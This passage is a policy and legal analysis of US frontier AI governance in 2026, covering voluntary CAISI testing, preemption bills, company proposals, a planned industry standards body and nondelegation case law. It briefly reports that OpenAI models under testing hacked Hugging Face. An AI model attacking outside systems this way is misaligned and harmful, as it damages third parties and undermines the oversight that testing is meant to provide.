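The US federal government has left the companies almost every decision about frontier AI safety. In early December 2026, no federal law required a developer to write a safety framework, test a model for dangerous abilities, or hold back a model that failed. Federal policy consisted mainly of testing agreements, an executive order and an accord, and companies could decline all three. The binding rules on frontier safety that American developers faced came from California and the European Union, and rules from New York and Illinois were due to follow from 2027.

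### Voluntary tests and promises

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 to examine their major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025 and continued the testing.

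The agreements give CAISI access to models but no control over what a company does with them. No statute requires a developer to sign an agreement, wait for CAISI's results or act on them. CAISI also lacks a permanent legal basis. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI asked Congress to provide one, to give CAISI more money and staff, and eventually to require developers to submit their most capable models.

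If CAISI tested Company B's model and found the same 15-point rise in novices' success at the laboratory task, it could warn other agencies and the company, but Company B could still release the model the same day.

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order called Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. The order focuses on voluntary preclearance, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis of OpenAI's proposals that Khan (2026) wrote for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Under such a system, developers can choose whether to bring a model to the government before release.

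On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), though the White House was considering whether to give it legal force (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Without a federal standard, auditors will often have to assess a company against its own policy.

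### Preemption and the bills in Congress

The federal government has declined to set binding rules of its own and has repeatedly tried to stop the states from setting theirs. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Republican lawmakers revived the idea that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

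The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move towards preemption since then. It argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC's claim about the president is well founded, because an executive order cannot displace state law without authority from Congress or the Constitution. Its claim about agencies is too broad, since an agency can preempt state law if Congress has authorized it to. But no federal statute clearly gives an agency that power over frontier AI safety.

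Congress could preempt state laws itself. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

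House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates opposed it. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft's twice-yearly audits would have been more frequent than Illinois's annual ones, but three years of preemption is a long time to stop states from responding to new risks. In slightly less time, between September 2023 and July 2026, Anthropic revised its safety policy at least eight times.

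By late July, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) was also before the House. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) suggests that the bill could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI.

The November elections made binding rules more likely but did not change the law. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are now possible. The three main frontier AI bills in Congress in December would set a federal minimum and leave stronger state laws in place.

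None of those bills is close to becoming law. Any bill Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Trump could also veto a new bill. In September he dismissed warnings about AI's risks as "hoaxes", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's blueprint, published on 2 June 2026, proposed "reverse federalism", in which states try out rules and Congress then adopts them for the whole country. The national rules would build on California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Companies would publish safety frameworks, undergo an annual independent audit, report serious incidents, secure their model weights and protect whistleblowers. Congress would then preempt state laws aimed at "the same frontier safety risks".

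The federal duties OpenAI proposes would be stricter than the state ones in some ways. California requires companies to describe their approach to safeguards, whereas OpenAI's proposal would require them to "implement appropriate safeguards" and explain why any remaining risk is under control. But companies would still have much of the say over which safeguards are appropriate.

The largest addition is a compulsory CAISI evaluation, which would work like this:

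1. Congress makes CAISI permanent and gives it the money, staff and secure computers it needs.
2. Once CAISI is ready, developers of the most capable models must submit them before public release.
3. CAISI tests each model's abilities and safeguards by a deadline set in law, and recommends changes.
4. The company decides whether to release the model, and publishes the findings and its response to them.
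5. If CAISI misses the deadline, the company may release the model without penalty.

CAISI would therefore have no power to block a release. If it advised Company B to add a stronger filter, Company B could refuse, publish its reasons and go ahead. The advice might still have some effect, because OpenAI opposes blanket protection from liability, and a company that had ignored a written government warning would be in a weak position if victims later sued. OpenAI justifies the limit on CAISI's role partly by saying that evaluation needs several sources of expertise, not "a single institutional gatekeeper", and that a new institution should take on responsibilities gradually. These are reasons to let others test models too and to wait before giving CAISI a veto, but they are weaker reasons for ruling one out.

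The proposed duty to report incidents also has a gap, because it covers only incidents "involving deployed models". The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested, so a law with that wording might not have required OpenAI to report the attack.

Fatima Faisal Khan reviewed the blueprint clause by clause, and her most serious objection is about timing. Congress can preempt state laws as soon as it passes a statute, but CAISI would need years to develop test methods and certify assessors. If preemption came first, companies would be free of the state laws before the federal system could replace them. Congress could avoid this by delaying preemption until CAISI had begun its evaluations, but OpenAI did not propose that. It wrote only that preemption should come with a comprehensive federal framework "in place", which could mean enacted or in operation.

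Khan also found that several central terms have no settled meaning. OpenAI uses "severe risk" to define the duty to evaluate models, but never defines the term. There is no agreed way to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement or the risk of losing control of a model. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop measures for self-improvement with the companies and others, so the companies would help design their own tests. Khan warns that definitions can take a long time, citing a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, the government still had no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

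She makes several other criticisms:

- The deadline makes the evaluation only as strong as CAISI's staffing, because a company can simply wait for an overworked agency to run out of time.
- The annual audit would check whether a company followed its own framework, but not whether its public report was complete or its redactions were justified. Khan suggests giving a regulator the unredacted version.
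- OpenAI would build a market of private assessors from scratch, although there are only about five frontier developers. Government assessors might be faster and more independent.
- The cost of audits and evaluations could deter start-ups from building frontier models, depending on where Congress set the threshold and who paid.
- OpenAI wants CAISI to update its standards over time, but does not mention the public comment and reasoned explanations that US law normally requires when an agency changes binding rules. Without them, the companies with the most technical expertise would find it easier to influence the changes.

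Khan thought Congress could adopt the transparency rules quickly, because SB 53 and the EU code already offer templates. But state law already imposes most of those duties on the largest developers. California officials recommended in November that the state set its own minimum standards, which preemption would also prevent. OpenAI has since moved towards supporting stricter regulation, but in the blueprint it left release decisions to the developer.

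### Amodei's proposal for binding powers

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails testing, a power that OpenAI would withhold from CAISI. In June 2026 he published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and Anthropic published a detailed framework alongside it. Both propose a testing regime like the one the Federal Aviation Administration uses to certify aircraft. The agency could then stop Company B from releasing its model even if the company disagreed with the test.

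In late November he went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation built on five principles:

- **Risk assessment:** companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
- **Testing and auditing:** outsiders would test the models and check the companies' work.
- **Embedded evaluators:** outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
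- **Speed limits:** a company would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- **Pacing:** the government could block training that it considered too risky.

The last three would apply before a company tried to release a model. This matters because a model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it, as it did at Hugging Face, and because a company can use an unreleased model to build a more powerful one. OpenAI would have outside assessors periodically review internal use, but would not give the government the power to stop that use.

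Anthropic has adopted some of these ideas voluntarily. According to Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026), it has begun working with embedded evaluators and follows a 14-day version of the speed limit. The company can change these practices, as it has changed its safety policy, so they don't have the force that Amodei wants from a law.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the proposal initially met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Amodei runs one of the companies that could most easily afford to comply, so his support for the rules is not evidence that they are well designed. But he is also asking for a power that the government could use against Anthropic, which would probably be among the first companies to reach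 the speed limit.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

A third proposal would give the job to a US standards body that the industry pays for. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made the proposal on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers. It would have federal oversight and a board that included independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

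The body would set benchmarks, and any company whose model reached them would count as a frontier lab. At first, labs would voluntarily share each new model up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models from any country would have to pass them before being deployed in the US. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if necessary.

Hassabis expected the body to consult the labs when writing its first tests. Later it would keep some tests secret, because a company that knows the questions can train its model to answer them. Until then, a good result would be weaker evidence that a model was safe.

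Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, had endorsed Hassabis's plan. Hassabis wanted the body running by the end of the year and described his talks with the administration as "very positive", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Three days after he published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was involved in developing (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Council on Foreign Relations).

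The White House drafted an executive order, but it did not win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the same reporting, adds that the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

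Most of what is known about their plan comes from unnamed people who spoke to the technology news site The Information, and OpenAI has confirmed much less.

| OpenAI has confirmed | The Information has reported |
|---|---|
| It is working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body | The body would operate without government oversight |
| The idea came from Hassabis's proposal for a self-regulator like FINRA | Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI |
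| | The companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 |

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* revealed the talks on 13 September, and OpenAI made its statement on 15 September. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without the government.

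The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly working to set up would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and decide what qualifications auditors need. It would also turn the labs' earlier voluntary commitments into specific standards, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). That could make the vaguer promises much easier to check.

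The working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself. 李 reports that some members doubted CAISI had enough resources for the increasingly complex tests that frontier models need, and wanted to supplement its work. They had not settled how to divide the work with CAISI.

Membership was also undecided. The planners did not expect to include Meta or many open-model developers in the first round of evaluations, though the standards could later cover their models if those became capable enough. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, had already accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needed guardrails but objected to who would write them.

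The group had discussed possible leaders, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump White House, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. It had not yet approached everyone on its list. By early December the companies did not appear to have announced a launch, members or rules.

Three of the four companies that founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 are behind the new plan; the fourth founder was Microsoft. The forum publishes guidance and helps its members share research and information about threats, but it does not license auditors or decide whether a model is fit for release. The planned authority would set requirements that auditors could check, and might run tests itself. One person who had worked with the forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies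 in response to public concern.

### How close is the comparison with FINRA?

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation that writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses them and watches the markets for manipulation. Its members' fees pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it, as explained in Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Its power comes from a federal statute, the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which gives it four features that matter here:

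- **Compulsory membership.** Nearly every firm that trades securities with the public must join.
- **Government approval of rules.** FINRA must file its rule changes with the SEC. Most need the SEC's approval after public comment, and the SEC can also amend or delete existing rules.
- **Power to expel.** FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member. An expelled firm generally cannot go on dealing with the public, because it must be a member to do so.
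- **Right of appeal.** A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal appeals court.

Even with these features, FINRA faces court challenges over whether a private body may hold so much power. Hassabis's original proposal would eventually have had something like the first and third features, because companies would have had to pass the tests to enter the US market. He also wanted federal oversight, but did not say whether a federal agency would approve each rule or hear appeals.

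The body that the three companies reportedly plan would have none of the four in FINRA's form.

| | FINRA | Planned authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Must companies join? | Yes, by federal law | No |
| Does a regulator approve its rules? | Yes, the SEC | No |
| What can it do to a company that breaks a rule? | Fine it, suspend it or put it out of business as a broker | The companies have not said, but it could not stop a release |
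| Where can a company appeal? | To the SEC and then a federal court | Only to the body itself, if it sets up a process, or through an ordinary lawsuit |

Compulsory membership is the most important of these, because without it a company can avoid any penalty by leaving. Suppose the authority forbade the release of any model that raised novices' success at the laboratory task by more than 10 points. Company B could resign and release its 15-point model the next day. It would be somewhat embarrassed, and customers or insurers might object if they had come to rely on the authority's approval. By contrast, a broker that resigned from FINRA to escape a rule would generally have to stop trading with the public.

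The authority could recreate part of FINRA's system through a contract in which members agree to pay fines, give notice before leaving and accept the decisions of an independent appeals panel. But the contract would bind only the companies that signed it, and those most in need of stricter rules have the least reason to sign.

Government approval of rules also protects firms that had no part in writing them. The Exchange Act forbids FINRA from burdening competition more than necessary, and the SEC must check that it complies. If the new authority's tests favoured closed models over open ones, Cohere or Meta would have no equivalent regulator to complain to, although antitrust law limits what rivals may agree.

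The number of members also matters. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can usually discipline one without endangering its budget. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic shared the new body's costs equally, each would provide a third of its income. Its managers, however independent, would find it hard to ignore a threat by any of the three to leave.

The authority's standards could still gain some legal force through California's SB 53. A standard agreed by the three leading labs would be an obvious candidate for the "industry-consensus best practices" that frameworks must address. A company that promised in its framework to follow the standard would be bound by it until it amended the framework, even if it left the authority.

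## Can a government lawfully make private standards binding?

A US legislature or agency can lawfully make a privately written standard binding, as long as a public body chose that particular text or has the final say over changes to it. The legal risk is greatest when the private body can change the law simply by issuing a new edition. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic set up their planned standards body, these rules will limit how far Congress or an agency can require other developers to follow the body's standards.

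### Incorporation by reference

A federal agency normally has to print a rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, before enforcing it. Under 5 U.S.C. 552(a)(1), the agency can instead cite a document published elsewhere, which then becomes part of the rule. This is called incorporation by reference. For example, a rule could require developers to test for biological risk "by the method in Standard X, 2027 edition", without printing the method.

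According to Bremer (2013), a US federal agency can incorporate a private standard into its regulations by reference if the document is "reasonably available to the class of persons affected" and the Director of the Federal Register approves the incorporation. The standard then has the force of law, like any other regulation.

The Director's rules require the agency to cite the document in precise and complete language (eCFR, *What is the proper language of incorporation?*). Approval covers only the edition the agency submitted, and "future amendments or revisions of the publication are not included" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018). Since January 2015, agencies have also had to summarise the document and explain what they did to make it available (Office of the Federal Register, *Incorporation by Reference*, 2014).

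None of this tests whether the standard is good. The agency decides that, and it first needs Congress to give it power over the subject. CAISI has no such power, so it could not make a test method compulsory just by citing it.

Where an agency has the power, federal policy pushes it towards private standards. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires agencies to use technical standards from "voluntary consensus standards bodies" unless that would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that writes its own standard instead must explain why to the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The Office's Circular A-119, last revised in 2016, defines such bodies as having an open process, no single dominant interest, a way to appeal, and a process for trying to resolve objections before adopting a standard.

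A standards body run by three AI companies might not qualify for the circular's official preference, because the largest developers would dominate it. An agency could still use the body's standards, since the circular allows other private standards too. If the companies want the preference, they have a reason to give academics, smaller developers and public-interest groups real votes.

### Why the edition matters

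Suppose the 2027 edition of Standard X forbids the release of any model that raises novices' success rate at the dangerous laboratory task by more than 10 percentage points. In 2029, the standards body raises the limit to 20.

If the law cites the 2027 edition (static incorporation), the limit stays at 10 until a public body changes it. If the law cites Standard X "as amended" (dynamic incorporation), the limit becomes 20 on the day the new edition comes out. Company B could then release its 15-point model, even though no official had decided that 15 points was safe.

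Static incorporation is legally safer than dynamic incorporation because the government could read the privately drafted text before making it binding. With dynamic incorporation, the legislature agrees to rules that nobody has written yet.

In Pennsylvania, the validity of a law adopting a private standard depended on whether it named a specific edition. State law required doctors to measure an injured worker's impairment using "the most recent edition" of a guide published by the American Medical Association. The guide was in its fourth edition when the legislature passed the law in 1996, but Mary Ann Protz's doctor used the sixth. The result reduced her status from total to partial disability, which put a time limit on her benefits. In *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board* (2017), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that the legislature had unlawfully delegated its power to the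 association, which could change the formula at will. The legislature responded in 2018 with a law that named the sixth edition, the same one Protz's doctor had used, and the state's courts upheld it.

Some governments rule out dynamic incorporation. The Illinois General Assembly's rule *Incorporation by Reference* adopts outside standards as of a specified date and excludes later editions. The Federal Register's limit on editions has much the same effect on federal agencies, but Congress could still write a dynamic reference into a statute.

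A static reference becomes outdated over time. The US workplace safety agency adopted many industry standards in 1971, and decades later its rules still cited some editions from the 1960s. The problem is worse in frontier AI, where a test method could be obsolete before an agency finished adopting it.

### The private nondelegation doctrine

The private nondelegation doctrine limits the federal government's use of dynamic references. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) explains that the government may not give a private party unsupervised governmental power. A private body may help an agency only if it works under the agency's "authority and surveillance". The doctrine rests partly on the separation of powers and partly on the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, since a firm may not be treated fairly when its competitors write its rules.

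The main rulings turn on how much power the public body had.

| Arrangement | What the private body did | What the public body could do | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal wages and hours (Supreme Court, 1936) | Large producers and miners agreed terms that bound the rest | Nothing to change the terms | Unlawful |
| Coal prices (Supreme Court, 1940) | Boards of producers proposed minimum prices | Approve, reject or modify them | Lawful |
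| Telephone subsidies (Supreme Court, 2025) | A non-profit estimated costs and revenues | Revise the estimates and set the charge | Lawful |
| Original horseracing rules (Fifth Circuit, 2022) | A private authority wrote the rules | Check that they were consistent with the statute | Unlawful |
| Amended horseracing rules (Fifth and Sixth Circuits) | The same | Cancel, add to or change any rule | Lawful |
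| Horseracing enforcement (Fifth and Sixth Circuits) | The authority investigated, fined and sued | Review fines afterwards, and make rules | The courts disagree |
| Expulsion from FINRA (D.C. Circuit, 2024) | FINRA could expel a broker at once | Review the expulsion afterwards | Probably unlawful |

The 1936 case *Carter v. Carter Coal* is the closest to what smaller AI companies fear. A federal law let the producers of two-thirds of the country's coal agree on maximum hours with the miners' representatives, and everyone else had to comply. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the power went to private persons whose interests were often opposed to those of their competitors.

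Congress tried again, and the Court upheld the new law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940). The change that made it lawful was quite small. Coal producers still drafted the prices, but a federal commission decided whether to adopt them.

The Court confirmed this approach by six votes to three in June 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*. Telephone companies must pay into a fund that subsidises services for people who would otherwise lack them. A private non-profit estimates the fund's costs and the companies' revenues, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses those figures to set the charge. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the figures. The Court replied that it was enough if the non-profit's recommendations could not take effect without the FCC's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

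That sentence is very helpful to anyone who wants an agency to adopt industry AI standards. Read literally, it would let an agency with three staff approve every edition the industry sent it without violating the Constitution. There is some doubt, because the Court also thought it important that the non-profit made no policy and was "just doing arithmetic", and choosing between a 10-point and a 20-point limit is plainly policy. But the coal boards of 1940 also made policy when they proposed prices, so the better reading is that an industry body may propose policy if an agency can refuse it.

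### What the horseracing cases add

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 has become the main test of the doctrine. It had a private non-profit, which the courts call the Authority, write national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve any proposed rule that was consistent with the act, even if it disagreed with the policy. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question the Authority's view.

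The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held in 2022 that this was unlawful. Congress then let the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules, copying the SEC's power over FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits now agree that the amendment fixed the rulemaking problem. An agency's power to approve private rules may therefore not be enough if it cannot reject them on the merits.

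The two courts disagree about enforcement. In June, Judge Duncan (2026) wrote for the Fifth Circuit in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* that investigating, fining and suing are executive powers, and that the Authority could use them without asking the FTC. By that month the Authority's website listed more than 3,300 enforcement rulings. The FTC can review a fine, but the fine normally takes effect first, and if a horse owner settles, the case may never reach the FTC. The act gives the FTC no role when the Authority asks a court for an injunction.

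Duncan compared this to a city that lets a club of car enthusiasts use their own radar guns to catch speeding drivers, then stop and ticket them. He argued that anyone would say the club was enforcing the law, even if the mayor could cancel a ticket later.

In *State of Oklahoma et al. v. United States et al.* (December 2025), the Sixth Circuit upheld the same provisions because the act gives the FTC the final say. The FTC could use its rulemaking power to restrict searches, or to make the Authority get permission before it brings a case. The Fifth Circuit answered that an agency cannot use a rule to redistribute powers that Congress assigned by statute.

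The federal government sides with the Sixth Circuit. In *Brief for the Federal Respondents*, Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026) give the example of a rule on how often a jockey may strike a horse. The Authority watches a video of the race and imposes a penalty, and the FTC can watch the same video and decide for itself. Sauer and colleagues argue that this makes the Authority's decision, in effect, only a recommendation. The example is convincing because the evidence is simple and complete. The argument would be less convincing if an inspector had searched an AI company's offices, since nobody can undo a search on appeal.

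Part of the disagreement is about the type of lawsuit. The challengers attacked the whole act before any particular penalty, so they had to show that it would be invalid in every application. The Sixth Circuit thought one lawful use was enough to defeat the challenge and left harder cases for later. Both sides have asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and their petitions were pending on 8 September 2026.

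FINRA's legal position is stronger, but not completely secure. The SEC can enforce FINRA's rules itself, take away FINRA's power to enforce them, and remove FINRA's directors for cause. The FTC has none of these powers over the horseracing Authority. Duncan relied on that contrast but expressly gave no opinion on whether FINRA is constitutional. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit stopped FINRA from expelling a broker before the SEC could review the decision, because an expelled broker might be out of business by the time it won its appeal. The court let FINRA's disciplinary case go ahead in the meantime.

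In all these cases, the working test is whether a public body keeps real control. If a private body writes the rules, the public body must be able to reject or change a rule because it disagrees with it. If a private body enforces them, the public body may also need to be able to intervene before a penalty does serious damage, though the courts have not settled this. An AI law that let an industry body write tests for an agency to approve would be fairly safe from legal challenge. A law that also let the industry body's inspectors fine developers or search their offices would be open to the same challenge as the horseracing act.

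Congress could avoid the private nondelegation problem by making the standards body part of the government. The Supreme Court treats Amtrak, the national passenger railway, as governmental because Congress created it and the government appoints most of its board, even though the statute says it is not governmental. A public AI standards body could have wider powers than a private one. But Congress would have to give it an intelligible principle to follow, and the president might have to appoint its senior officials with Senate confirmation.

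### Who may read and copy the standard?

Many standards bodies fund their work by selling copies of their standards, so people may have to buy a document to find out what the law requires. Courts in the United States and Europe have been moving towards free access, though on different grounds.

Peter Veeck posted the building codes of two small Texas towns on his website. The towns had adopted a model code that belonged to a private organisation, which objected. In *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress International* (2002), the Fifth Circuit held that once a town enacts a model code, the text is law and anyone may copy it. The court distinguished this from a law that refers to an outside standard, so its reasoning did not clearly apply to incorporation by reference.

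In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), the D.C. Circuit held that posting standards incorporated by reference into law for non-commercial purposes is fair use, an exception to copyright. Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit, had posted hundreds of technical standards online for free, and the standards bodies had not shown that the free copies seriously hurt their sales. The court did not decide whether a standard loses its copyright when a government incorporates it.

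Whether a company may publish such standards commercially is a harder question. UpCodes publishes building codes online and sells subscriptions. In a 2020 case about model building codes, a federal judge in New York found that UpCodes could publish text that governments had enacted, but left open whether it had also posted text they had not enacted. In October 2024 a judge in Philadelphia refused to make UpCodes take down standards from ASTM, one of the largest standards bodies, because UpCodes was likely to win on fair use. The city had adopted a building code that cited those standards, which made them indirectly binding. ASTM appealed.

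In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), a builder sued over stone that had caused cracks in a Dublin youth centre, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether it had jurisdiction to interpret the harmonised standard for the stone. The EU court held that it did, because the standard was part of EU law. A private body had drafted the standard, but the Commission had requested it, supervised the work and published the reference that gave it legal effect. This reasoning is close to the American test of public control, though the court was deciding its own jurisdiction, not whether the delegation was lawful.

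If a standard is part of the law, people have a strong claim to read it. In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024), the EU court held that the Commission should have released four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on nickel, because there was an overriding public interest in access. The court relied on the rules about access to EU documents and did not abolish copyright in standards.

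Unlike a building code, a binding AI standard may have to include a safety test that is partly secret, as Hassabis proposed, so that developers cannot train their models on the questions. As a compromise, a government could publish the method, the pass mark and the reasons for both, and have an agency hold the questions, as examiners do for medical licences. A company that failed would still need some way to challenge the result. No court appears to have decided how much of a compulsory AI test the government could withhold.

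### How companies have manipulated standards bodies

In each of two Supreme Court cases, a company used a standards body to damage a competitor, and antitrust law provided the remedy.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes a safety code for boilers that nearly every US state has made law. In the 1960s a small company, Hydrolevel, began selling a device that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. The device threatened McDonnell & Miller, which dominated the market. A McDonnell & Miller vice-president was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code.

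McDonnell & Miller's officials met the subcommittee's chairman and planned an inquiry to ASME about devices with a time delay, such as Hydrolevel's. ASME's staff passed the inquiry to the chairman, who had helped to draft it. His reply, on ASME's stationery, implied that such a device could be unsafe, and the company's salesmen used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product broke the code. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Court held ASME itself liable, although the society had not approved the scheme or gained from it. The Court wanted standards bodies to have a reason to police their volunteers.

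*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) involved steel companies that manipulated a private standards body while following its rules. The body, the National Fire Protection Association, publishes an electrical code that state and local governments routinely adopt. An expert panel had supported a proposal to allow plastic tubing, which would have competed with steel, for electrical wires in buildings. The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its 1980 meeting, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

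The steel companies argued that influencing the code counted as lobbying because governments would adopt it. Antitrust law generally protects lobbying, even by companies that want to hurt a rival. The Court rejected the argument because the association was a private body whose members had economic reasons to restrain competition. But it considered only the harm that the private vote did in the market, not harm from a government's later decision to adopt the code. A company that openly persuaded an agency to approve a self-serving AI standard would therefore be much harder to sue than one that packed the standards committee.

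Since 2004, a federal law has limited the antitrust damages that standards bodies can face. If a body notifies the government of its work and follows open and balanced procedures like those in Circular A-119, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, instead of the usual three times that amount. This protection does not cover companies that take part in the body's work.

Antitrust law works better against standards that shut out a competitor than against standards that are too weak. Meta or Cohere might have a case if a new AI standard made it impossible to release an open-weight model. But if every developer quietly agreed on an easy test, none of them would have a reason to complain, and people outside the industry could not easily show the kind of injury that antitrust law requires. The government could still sue, as it did in 1969, when the Justice Department accused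 the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting it.

### Four possible AI laws

Suppose Congress wants to use Standard X, with its 10-point limit, and is considering four ways to write the law. In 2029 the standards body adopts the 20-point limit and adds a security test that open-weight models cannot pass.

| What a developer must follow | Effect of the 2029 edition | Exposure to a private nondelegation challenge |
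|---|---|---|
| Its own framework | None, unless the developer adopts it | Low |
| Standard X, 2027 edition | None until Congress amends the law | Lowest |
| Standard X, as amended | Binding at once | Highest |
| Standard X, with each change subject to an agency's approval | Binding if the agency approves it | Low if the agency can refuse or change it |

The law that binds developers to Standard X "as amended" is the most open to challenge. An open-weight developer would lose the right to release its models because of a vote by a private body that its rivals might control, and no official would have reviewed the change. This is very close to *Carter Coal*. Independent directors would help answer the due process objection. The horseracing Authority's board, for example, has five members from outside the industry and four from inside it, and the Fifth Circuit rejected the claim that self-interested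 competitors were in charge. But the body would still be private, so independent directors would not cure the lack of public control.

A law that requires developers to follow their own safety frameworks delegates a great deal to them in practice but creates little of this legal risk. Each framework binds only the company that wrote it, so no developer can claim that a competitor is governing it. A developer could more plausibly object that its own framework was too vague to give fair warning of a penalty.

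The law that names the 2027 edition is the easiest to defend, since Congress itself would have chosen the 10-point limit. But developers would have to keep using the same test as it aged, and Congress would have to pass a new law to correct even an obvious mistake.

Agency approval is the best compromise between flexibility and legal safety. But if the agency had to approve any edition that was "consistent with" the statute, the law would have the same flaw that led the Fifth Circuit to hold the first horseracing act unconstitutional. Letting an edition take effect automatically when the agency missed a deadline would also be risky, because the Supreme Court's reasoning depends on the agency's approval. Congress should let the agency reject an edition on its merits and write its own amendment. It should also give the agency enough staff to use those powers, although the Constitution probably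 does not require that.

States would have to answer a different set of questions, because the federal separation of powers does not apply to them. The Fourteenth Amendment's due process guarantee does. In 1928, in *Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust v. Roberge*, the Supreme Court relied on it to strike down a Seattle ordinance that let neighbours block a home for elderly poor people for any reason they liked. Beyond that, each state has its own constitution:

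- **Pennsylvania** rejected the medical guide's automatic updates in *Protz*, so a law that followed Standard X as amended would probably fail there.
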